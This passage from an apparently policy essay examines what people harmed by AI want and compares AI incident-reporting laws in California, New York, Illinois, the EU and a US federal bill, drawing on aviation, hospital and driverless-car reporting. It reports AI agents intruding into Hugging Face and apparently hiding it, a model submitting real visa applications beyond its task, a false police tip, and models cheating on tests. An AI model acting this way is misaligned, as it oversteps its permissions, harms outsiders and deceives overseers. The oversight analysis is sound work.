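The desire for punishment may be harder to measure, because wanting revenge is also embarrassing to admit. Only 12% of the New Zealand letters asked for discipline or punishment. But when Friele and Sluijs asked about it directly, only 34% of Dutch complainants called it unimportant. They also describe an Australian survey of 290 people whose complaints an official commission had closed. Most wanted stern measures, and they were more likely to be satisfied if the commission had taken strong action against the doctor. So the studies do not justify assuming that injured people have little interest in seeing someone punished.

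### What families suing AI companies ask for

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and isolated him from his family. In *Written Testimony* (2025), Matthew Raine told a US Senate subcommittee that the parents' one request was for OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT is safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. Bloomberg Law's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025) reports that he also said he hoped speaking out would spare other families.

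Raine (2025) asked for more in *Questions for the Record*, his later written answers to senators. He wanted Congress to question OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about what the company knew and when, and he wanted mandatory safety testing and "real penalties". When asked about contract terms that keep disputes out of court, he said it would have been an outrage if the family had never learned the truth.

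Raine stressed prevention and explanation as much as injured patients do, and penalties more. He was speaking, though, to legislators, who can summon witnesses and pass laws but were not there to award him damages. His testimony therefore cannot show how much compensation matters to the family.

In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that litigates against technology companies, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His father, Charbel Habib, said AI would help cure cancer, and asked what purpose there was in letting it engage with children. A lawyer for the plaintiffs in the other two cases said that the "AI arms race must be stopped". The lawyer's demand is broader than the father's question, although both appear in the same press release.

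Lawyers can also change what their clients want. Relis (2007), in *It's Not About the Money!*, argues that researchers have neglected how plaintiffs see their aims after lawyers have taught them what courts can do and turned their disputes into legal claims. A parent who first asks why a chatbot behaved as it did may, a year later, be claiming that the product was defective.

A settlement may leave the question of fault unanswered. Megan Garcia, another parent who testified at the Senate hearing, had sued over the death of her 14-year-old son (Tech Policy Press, *US Senate Hearing on Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged him to take his life. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several such cases. The terms were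 not immediately available, ABC 17 News reported, but Character.AI and the families' lawyers promised to keep working together on youth safety. The families may have obtained money and some assurance about prevention, but the public did not get a court's finding on whether anyone was at fault.

All these parents believe that a company behaved badly, so their statements cannot show what people want after learning that everyone took proper care. They have also suffered an extreme loss, whereas someone wrongly refused a loan by software may mainly want the loan. Research on medical claims offers little help, because little of it covers AI. *Understanding the Factors that Shape Patient Choices in Bringing a Claim*, by Assame, Yeowell and colleagues, found only 17 relevant records on claims against the NHS in England, and no empirical research on how AI might affect the decision to claim.

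### Which of these wants need a culprit?

| What people want | Function | Who could provide it in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Money and care | Redress | An insurer or fund |
| An explanation | Institutional learning and moral expression | Someone with the records and the authority to disclose them |
| Assurance that it will not recur | Institutional learning and deterrence | Someone who can change or withdraw the agent |
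| An admission | Moral expression | The hospital and developer, but only of error and harm |
| Consequences for someone | Deterrence and moral expression | The companies can bear costs, but nobody deserves punishment |

The triage patient can get an explanation from people who did nothing wrong, as long as those people know what happened or can be required to find out. A junior receptionist reading from a prepared statement would not be enough. Preventing a recurrence takes even more authority. The hospital can add a second check, but only the developer can correct the agent everywhere it is used.

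Most of the Dutch complainants wanted professionals to admit a mistake when they had made one. In the triage case, the hospital can truthfully admit that the agent ranked the patient too low and that the delay caused the injury, but not that it was careless. Vincent's respondents also wanted doctors to realise what they had done. Remorse would be out of place for a blameless clinician, who can still do part of this by listening to the patient and understanding what the injury has meant.

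Some consequences do not require fault either, such as the model withdrawal that Raine requested from OpenAI or a penalty on the company without proof of fault. But punishing a particular person requires that person to be culpable. IICSA's *Aims and objectives*, from the official inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales, describes a claimant who wanted his abusers convicted, which neither an insurer's cheque nor a new safety procedure could have achieved. If nobody wronged the triage patient, no institution should try to satisfy a wish to see someone punished.

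Even people with a reasonable complaint often do not get the consequences they want. Bismark and colleagues studied complaints about informed consent made to health complaints commissions in Australia and New Zealand, and compared what people wanted with what they received. Fewer than one in ten of those who wanted sanctions got them.

The triage patient does not know at first that nobody was careless, and may suspect a cover-up if the hospital itself says so. In the Dutch survey, 87% of complainants put the highest importance on the impartiality of the committee hearing their complaint. The patient would have more reason to accept that nobody was to blame if an independent investigator had questioned the hospital and the developer, seen their records, and been free to conclude otherwise.

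## Which AI incidents must be reported, and to whom?

An independent investigator can't question the hospital and the developer about an incident that no one outside them has heard of. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, observes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) that the public learned of recent AI break-ins only from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that ran the agents, and the companies the agents broke into. Reporting laws make some of these disclosures mandatory, whether or not anyone is at fault.

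Lawmakers also want evidence for future rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that AI changes so quickly that early rules may be wrong, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. California responded by letting companies design their own safety practices while requiring them to disclose enough for the state to check.

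### The state laws

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

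- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's numerical weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that a weapon, a cyberattack or a model beyond human control, for example, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test whose purpose was to provoke such deception.

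The report can be very short. It must give the date, a plain statement of what happened, why the incident qualifies, and whether the company was using the model internally. Nobody can obtain the report through a public-records request. From 2027, the state will produce an annual report that combines and anonymises information about the incidents.

In California, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but do not face that fine (METR, 2026). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded in September 2025 that amendments to the bill had limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

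New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. They define a critical safety incident as California does but give developers only 72 hours to report one. New York's reports go to its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to its emergency management agency and attorney general. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's 72 hours begin when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait until it is certain. New York can also fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, and its regulators can write detailed rules. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The auditors will check whether a company followed its safety procedures, not whether its models are safe.

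### The European rules

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, usually those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

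The code requires much more than California's plain statement. A developer must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. The AI Office has been able to enforce Article 55 since August 2026.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as emergency triage software, whether or not they use a powerful model. Developers report to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or sooner for a death or a serious disruption of infrastructure. Reporting was due to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built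 into products that other EU safety laws cover.

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to a person's health (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The triage patient's permanent injury would qualify once Article 73 applies. The developer must report when it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm. A 40% chance that the delay caused the injury might meet that test, but it would be too low for the patient to succeed in a claim on a fund that requires proof on the balance of probabilities. None of the American state laws would cover the injury, even if the triage agent ran on a frontier model, because a wrong ranking is not one of the four kinds of event.

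When the European Commission published its reporting template for general-purpose models, it made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. If it were, a developer that had taken proper care would have to either admit to something it had not done or argue that the incident was not serious. Separating reporting from admitting fault lets the authority collect facts before anyone decides whether somebody was to blame. The AI Office can still find from those facts that the developer broke the law, and act legal doubts whether companies can be sure the principle will hold in practice.

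### Federal proposals and guidance

No federal law generally requires American AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, describe some narrower duties. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on notifying people whose personal data a breach has exposed. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may not have to disclose it.

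Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act (2026) on 25 June. His bill would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about model behaviour such as evading human oversight, resisting shutdown or trying to get into systems without permission. Developers would also have to report attempts to steal model weights and the discovery that a model could greatly help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. The maximum penalty would be $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offence.

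The reports would be secret, though the department would have to inform congressional leaders about them. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could use it to regulate or penalise the developer, except to penalise it for breaking the reporting law. An injured person could still sue but would have to get the evidence from other sources.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Another bill with reporting requirements had cleared its committee by mid-September, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of that summer's AI bills had reached the House floor.

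In October 2026, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing.

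The guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company. Hoefer's example is an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The government processed none of them.

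| Rule | Starts | Usual deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Similar to California |
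| EU Article 55 | August 2025 | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Article 73 | December 2027 or August 2028 | 15 days | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Not yet law | 7 days | Commerce Department | $2 million a day |
| White House process | Announced October 2026 | Immediately | Federal officials | Not yet settled |

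The European fine is the higher of the two amounts, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

### Did anyone have to report the Hugging Face intrusion?

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced a breach on 16 July 2026. Five days later, OpenAI said that agents it was testing had caused it.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the event with California's four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody had suffered any. The fourth requires deception, and the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Outside investigators later found signs that they had, which strengthens the case for reporting. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because this test was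 not meant to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the damage to Hugging Face was limited and far from a catastrophe on the scale of 50 deaths.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office said the law was not intended to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference even if their laws had been in force.

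The officials' reading is defensible, but it shows that the definition is too narrow. Legislators wrote the law to get early evidence of catastrophic risk, and an attack by agents on an outside company, without instructions, is that kind of evidence. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes the intrusion would have been covered by his earlier, broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

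In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office. Fischer and Presta report that the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They also doubt that the AI Act required OpenAI to report, because the intrusion caused no death, injury or serious damage to property or infrastructure. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Also, one of the two models involved was unreleased, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company is still using only for research and development. But OpenAI had signed the code of practice, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to report them.

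The European notification gave an authority a reason to demand more detail. In California, the Office of Emergency Services had no report to follow up, though the attorney general announced his own investigation. But OpenAI's experience gives other companies a reason to read their duties narrowly, because reporting an incident when they may not have to can lead to an investigation, and they may never come to an authority's attention if they stay silent.

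The proposed federal law would probably have covered the intrusion, since trying to get into a system without permission is reportable behaviour. The law would exempt behaviour that appears solely because a test was meant to elicit it. OpenAI might have invoked that exemption, but the test measured hacking skills, not whether agents would attack a bystander. The intrusion also fits the federal guidance's definition of a control incident.

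### Why thresholds based on harm miss near misses

As Arnold and Llerena point out, officials learn little from a reporting law that covers only disasters. If AI kills 50 people, the government will hear about it anyway. Reports are more useful when they reveal a danger before it has killed anyone.

Suppose 50 hospitals use the triage agent, and in one year it ranks 400 patients dangerously low. Nurses notice 398 of the mistakes and move those patients up the queue, but the other two patients are seriously injured. If only harm must be reported, officials receive two reports, perhaps about patients with different illnesses, and might see no connection between them. The 398 near misses could show that most of the patients were taking a heart medicine that hid a warning sign, which would allow the developer to correct the agent everywhere. Article 73 would not require the developer to report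 any of these near misses.

The EU's code of practice requires the final report on a serious incident to include any related patterns the developer has found, such as data on near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn about near misses only after a serious incident has occurred.

A harm threshold also makes reporting depend partly on luck. Two companies could run the same careless test and lose control of their agents in the same way. If one agent reaches a hospital's computers and the other reaches a hobbyist's website, the first company might be the only one that has to report, although both have the same problem to fix.

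A clause in Moran's bill covers events that were reasonably likely to cause serious harm but did not, because of something other than the developer's safeguards, such as a third party's actions or luck. Excluding events that the safeguards stopped keeps the number of reports down, but it leaves out some useful ones. If four safeguards fail and a fifth stops an agent at the last moment, the clause does not require a report, even though other developers would benefit from knowing about the four failures.

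Even when a threshold does not require harm, it may require knowledge the company does not yet have. To decide whether the Hugging Face incident qualified in California, someone had to judge whether the agents had been deceptive and whether catastrophe had become more likely. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to provide the information needed to answer such questions. The company also makes the first judgement about its own case, and has an interest in deciding there is nothing to report.

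### Incidents that nobody has noticed

A duty to report does not help if the company has not noticed the event. Anthropic disclosed that in July 2026 one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay of roughly two months, but most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

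California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which brings the report forward by at most 12 days and would not have helped much in Philadelphia. A shorter deadline helps more when a company delays reporting an incident it has already found. OpenAI, for example, took a month to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal.

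Starting the reporting deadline at discovery also rewards companies for not looking for incidents. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents and have to report more of them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, other developers checked their records and found similar incidents they had missed. A reporting law therefore also needs to require monitoring, or at least records good enough to find an incident later.

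The victims of an incident may notice it first. Hugging Face detected its own breach, and California and New York let members of the public report incidents. But a victim may not be able to tell whose agent did the damage, or whether an agent did it.

### What GovAI would change

In September 2026 GovAI recommended that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents that happen while a company is training a model, testing it or using it internally. The second change matters because companies often have models more capable than anything they sell, and may run them with fewer safeguards. The Hugging Face intrusion, the visa applications and the tip to the Philadelphia police all happened during testing.

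GovAI also wants developers to preserve specified data, which would help investigators reconstruct an incident that a company noticed late. It wants developers to make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it, which would help a victim find out whom to contact.

GovAI would require an independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. EU law does not currently require one, and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could examine only what OpenAI allowed. After an investigation under GovAI's proposal, developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had done so and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. This process would especially suit incidents where no one is to blame, because another developer can repeat an innocent mistake as easily as a careless one.

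An independent investigation costs far more than a short notice, so it needs a higher threshold. The visa applications probably deserve a report but not an investigation. The Hugging Face intrusion deserved both, because the agents had reached another company's systems and the lessons applied to every developer running similar tests.

### Smaller models and agents

All the American state laws start from the computing power used to train a model. Matias and Zhang argue that this is a poor guide to the danger an AI agent poses. A modest model that can send payments, control a computer and work unsupervised may do more harm than a much larger one that only answers questions. They would base the duty to report on how independently a system acts, which tools it can use and where people use it.

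In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm, a malicious program that spreads from one machine to another. The developer of such a model usually cannot see what people do with it, so many incidents would go unreported if only developers had to report them. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from companies all along the supply chain, including those that build agents on other companies' models and those that use these agents.

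They are right about the triage agent, because the hospital knows that the patient waited too long, but only the developer can look for the same mistake elsewhere. Article 73 comes closer to what they want than the state laws do, because it depends on what a system is used for rather than how much computing went into it. But it covers only uses on the EU's high-risk list, so it might not cover a general-purpose agent that handles someone's email and bank account.

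The duty would be hard to enforce if it extended to every small business that uses an agent. A bakery whose ordering agent buys too much flour has had an AI failure, but no authority needs a report. A duty for smaller systems makes the most sense where people could suffer serious harm, as in hospitals, or where an agent can act on other people's computers.

### The case against broad duties

Reporting takes time from the engineers who understand the incident, often while they are still trying to stop it. Small companies would find this harder than large ones. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has opposed state AI laws partly because it fears too much regulation will slow development.

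A broad duty could also produce more reports than anyone can read. METR has found that AI models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. If each attempt to get around a safeguard were reportable, as a literal reading of Moran's bill suggests, a large developer might have to file thousands of reports, and an official could easily overlook the one that mattered. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses that information should be actionable and reach the right people.

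A government database of AI failures would describe weaknesses that some companies had not yet fixed, so a hacker who broke into it could learn how to defeat their safeguards. Reports may also contain trade secrets. Keeping reports secret reduces both risks but withholds them from outside researchers and other developers, who might learn from them.

These are good reasons to design the duty carefully, but not to wait until someone dies. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking companies for a simple notice while they are dealing with an incident and for details later, and letting them file less urgent reports in periodic batches. A developer could then send the total number of cheating attempts every three months, but individually report any agent that reached an outsider's computer. Stanford HAI's *Adverse event reporting for AI* adds that governments can start with a small system and expand it,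 without necessarily creating a new agency or spending huge sums.

The volume of reports is easier to manage if officials can change the reporting threshold. An agency could require individual reports of some new behaviour, then ask only for totals once researchers understood it. New York's regulators can make such rules, while California relies on its legislature to update the definitions. New York's approach seems better given how fast AI agents are changing, provided that companies get clear notice of what they must report.

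### What a report achieves by itself

A report directly serves only one of the four functions of blame, institutional learning. An authority learns from it that something happened, but someone still has to find out why and get the developer to change the product.

A report by itself does little to deter carelessness. Filing one is about as burdensome for a careful company as for a careless one, and a confidential report does not harm anyone's reputation. Companies are fined for failing to report an incident, not for causing it. A company may be more careful because a report can lead to an investigation, a lawsuit or bad publicity, but the deterrence then comes from what other people do with the information.

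The triage patient would get no money from a report and might never learn that it existed. Under Moran's bill, the patient's lawyer could not use it as evidence against the developer. The developer sends the report privately to an official, on a form stating that it is not an admission of wrongdoing, so the public does not learn from it that the patient suffered something they did not deserve.

How much anyone learns from the reports depends on who reads them. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report a developer files, but a short, plain statement will rarely explain why a model failed. If an office received reports from three hospitals and never compared them, it would make the same mistake as the developer whose support teams each recorded a one-off problem.

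## Do incident reports prevent later accidents?

A report prevents an accident only if other people act on it. Someone has to notice a failure, report it, work out the cause, recommend a change, make the change and check that it worked. If each of these six steps succeeded four times in five, all six would succeed for only about a quarter of hazards. AI reporting laws deal mostly with the second step. In aviation and medicine, the process often fails after the report has arrived and before anyone changes anything.

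### NASA's aviation reporting system

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. As NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, the accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences.

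Anyone can file a report. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, more than half from airline and air-taxi pilots and only 266 from air traffic controllers. Monthly totals now generally exceed 10,000.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The reporter's name stays on the form at first because an analyst may phone with questions. NASA then returns the name strip to the reporter as proof of filing, removes other identifying details, and destroys the original. The public can search a database of the anonymised reports.

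Reporters also get a limited safe harbour, which is a promise not to penalise people over what they report in good faith. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
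- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The waiver therefore lets a pilot who misreads an altitude keep flying, but it does not cover pilots who deliberately fly too low or who crash.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, but its analysts send alerts to people who can. They issued 36 alerts in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports received. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. NASA also says the reporting system contributed to larger changes, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule against non-essential activity during take-off and landing.

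NASA calls the number of accidents its reporting system has prevented "unknowable". Flying became safer over the same fifty years for many other reasons, including better aircraft, training and collision warnings. The number of reports doesn't show how many accidents were prevented either, because it depends on how willing people are to file them, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports.

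### Warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls there for years. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that some of them had described the same problems NTSB investigators later found. FAA data from 2018 to early 2025 showed 348 occasions when a helicopter and an aeroplane came within 500 feet of each other.

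Before the midair collision over the Potomac River, people had noticed the danger and reported it, but the FAA failed to analyse the reports properly. An investigator said the FAA had mostly reviewed events one at a time, looking for broken rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. She added that managers often discouraged reporting because reports made the facility look bad. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) says the FAA had not acted on changes that local controllers recommended.

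Looking for violations was a poor way to find this hazard, because a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude could pass about 75 feet below an airliner on its approach without either crew breaking a rule. The FAA removed that stretch of the route within about six weeks of the collision, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

### Many reports and little change in hospitals

Hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation, and in England staff filed 612,414 reports in the six months to March 2012. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviews 43 studies to assess what such reports achieve.

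Eight of the studies compared reports with other ways of finding incidents, and none gave firm evidence that reports work better. In one English hospital, patients' records showed unplanned transfers to intensive care and unplanned returns to the operating theatre that nobody had reported. But in an Australian intensive care unit, reports captured near misses and equipment problems that the patients' records left out.

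The other 35 studies looked at what happened after people reported incidents. In 33 of them, staff corrected something, for example by relabelling drugs or double-checking doses. Far fewer studies checked whether patients were safer as a result. Twelve described new training, but only one found evidence that it reduced errors. Some changes did work. After a children's hospital began having two people check each dispensed drug, its medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year. An American hospital group reported a 26% fall in adjusted death rates after introducing its reporting system, but it was running other safety programmes at the same time.

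Stavropoulou and colleagues also looked for what Chris Argyris and Donald Schön call double-loop learning, in which an organisation changes its policies or aims rather than only correcting an error within them. In the triage case, adding a second check would be single-loop learning. Asking whether the department has too few nurses to catch the agent's mistakes could lead to double-loop learning. Ten studies contained claims of double-loop learning, but none gave enough evidence to support them. Most of the researchers had not set out to measure such changes, so some may have gone unrecorded.

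In *The problem with incident reporting* (2015), the psychologist Carl Macrae attributes the problems with hospital incident reporting to how it was adapted from aviation. He describes the ideal as an "orange wire": someone finds a defective wire in one aircraft, and airlines quickly check every other aircraft of that type. Airlines can do this because they have decades of practice at investigating serious incidents. Hospitals set up systems to collect reports without building the same capacity to investigate. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the English and Welsh database, and another report of an ordinary fall rarely adds anything new.

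In Macrae's view, a first report needs little detail, because its purpose is to start an inquiry and early accounts are often wrong. This partly supports California's rule that developers need file only a short, plain statement, but the argument holds only if someone then investigates.

Hospital studies suggest that the process of learning from incidents commonly fails at two points. The first is reporting. Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 practitioners at a Canadian hospital and found that most fixed problems on the spot when they could and never reported them. They thought near misses were not worth reporting because no patient had been harmed. The second point comes after staff have processed a report. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites an earlier study in which only 3% of reported incidents led to written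 recommendations on avoiding a recurrence.

Counting reports is also a bad way to check whether a change worked. Suppose the triage agent makes 400 dangerous mistakes a year and nurses report half of them, so the developer receives 200 reports. The developer then corrects the agent, which now makes 300 dangerous mistakes a year. Encouraged by the response, nurses report 90% of these, so the developer receives 270 reports, more than before, even though patients are safer.

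### Does disclosure make companies more careful?

Reports might also prevent accidents by embarrassing companies into taking more care. American laws that require companies to tell customers about stolen personal data offer a way to test this, because states adopted them at different times. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses these differences and identity-theft data from the Federal Trade Commission to estimate that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. The same researchers had earlier estimated only 2%, using data for 2002 to 2007, according to *State Data Breach Notification Laws* by the security expert Bruce Schneier.

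Even the larger figure does not prove that companies became more careful, because customers who learn of a breach can protect themselves by watching their accounts or freezing their credit. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) tested whether companies have much to fear from disclosing a breach. It compared sales at 302 stores of an American retailer before and after the company disclosed a large breach, and found no evidence that customers stayed away.

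The average may hide differences between laws. The legal scholar Aniket Kesari, quoted in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, objects that scholars treat these laws as if they only informed consumers. Some also require companies to notify regulators, and the laws differ in how the state or individuals can enforce them. Disclosure has had clearer effects elsewhere. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

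Most reports under the new AI laws are confidential, so these laws may not have even the modest effect of the breach laws.

### Crash reports for automated cars

Since June 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars or advanced driver assistance. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* says the order applies if the system was on during the 30 seconds before the crash and, for example, someone died, someone went to hospital, or a pedestrian was hit. The company must report the crash whether or not its car caused it.

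Incident reports can lead to a change across a whole fleet. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating the driverless-taxi company Waymo after 22 reports of its cars hitting objects such as gates, chains and parked vehicles, or apparently disobeying traffic controls. Waymo updated its software and in May 2025 issued a recall covering 1,212 vehicles. Each of the collisions with gates and chains was trivial and injured nobody, but together they revealed a fault that could have mattered more if the obstacle had been a person.

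NHTSA has also checked whether a change worked. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to update Autopilot so that it would do more to keep drivers attentive. The following April, after crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

The data have faults. NHTSA acknowledges that companies sometimes reported the wrong type of automation, confusing driverless systems with driver assistance. In June 2025 the agency extended its reporting deadline from one day to five, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). It also stopped requiring a company to report a crash that another company had already reported, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Both changes save work, and the extra time should make reports more accurate. But the second change means investigators may less often have two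 companies' accounts of a crash to compare. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticizes the new order for doing little about companies that under-report.

### Cruise and the crime of leaving something out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

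Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day and again ten days later, and both times left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and California's utilities regulator fined it $112,500. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

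The driver who fled was clearly at fault for the first collision, but it is much less clear that anyone was at fault for the dragging. A court could find negligence only after deciding how careful engineers would have designed software for a very unusual event, whereas prosecutors could prove the report was false just by comparing it with what Cruise knew. A company that breaks a duty to report can therefore be found at fault for that even when nobody is to blame for the accident. If the triage agent's developer had to report the patient's injury and hid the agent's log, the developer would be at fault for hiding it, however carefully it had built the agent.

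As with the AI reporting laws, such penalties give companies a reason to be honest but little reason to prevent accidents. Concealment can also mislead people about the accident itself, because a company that lies about a crash looks guilty of causing it. But companies sometimes hide things that are merely embarrassing, so a regulator who has proved concealment still has to find out why the car moved.

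Companies should also be able to correct honest mistakes in their reports without a fine, such as an engineer's first explanation that turns out to be wrong. Cruise's case was different because the company already knew about the dragging when it filed its first report, and it left the dragging out of both that report and the second.

### What AI incident databases contain

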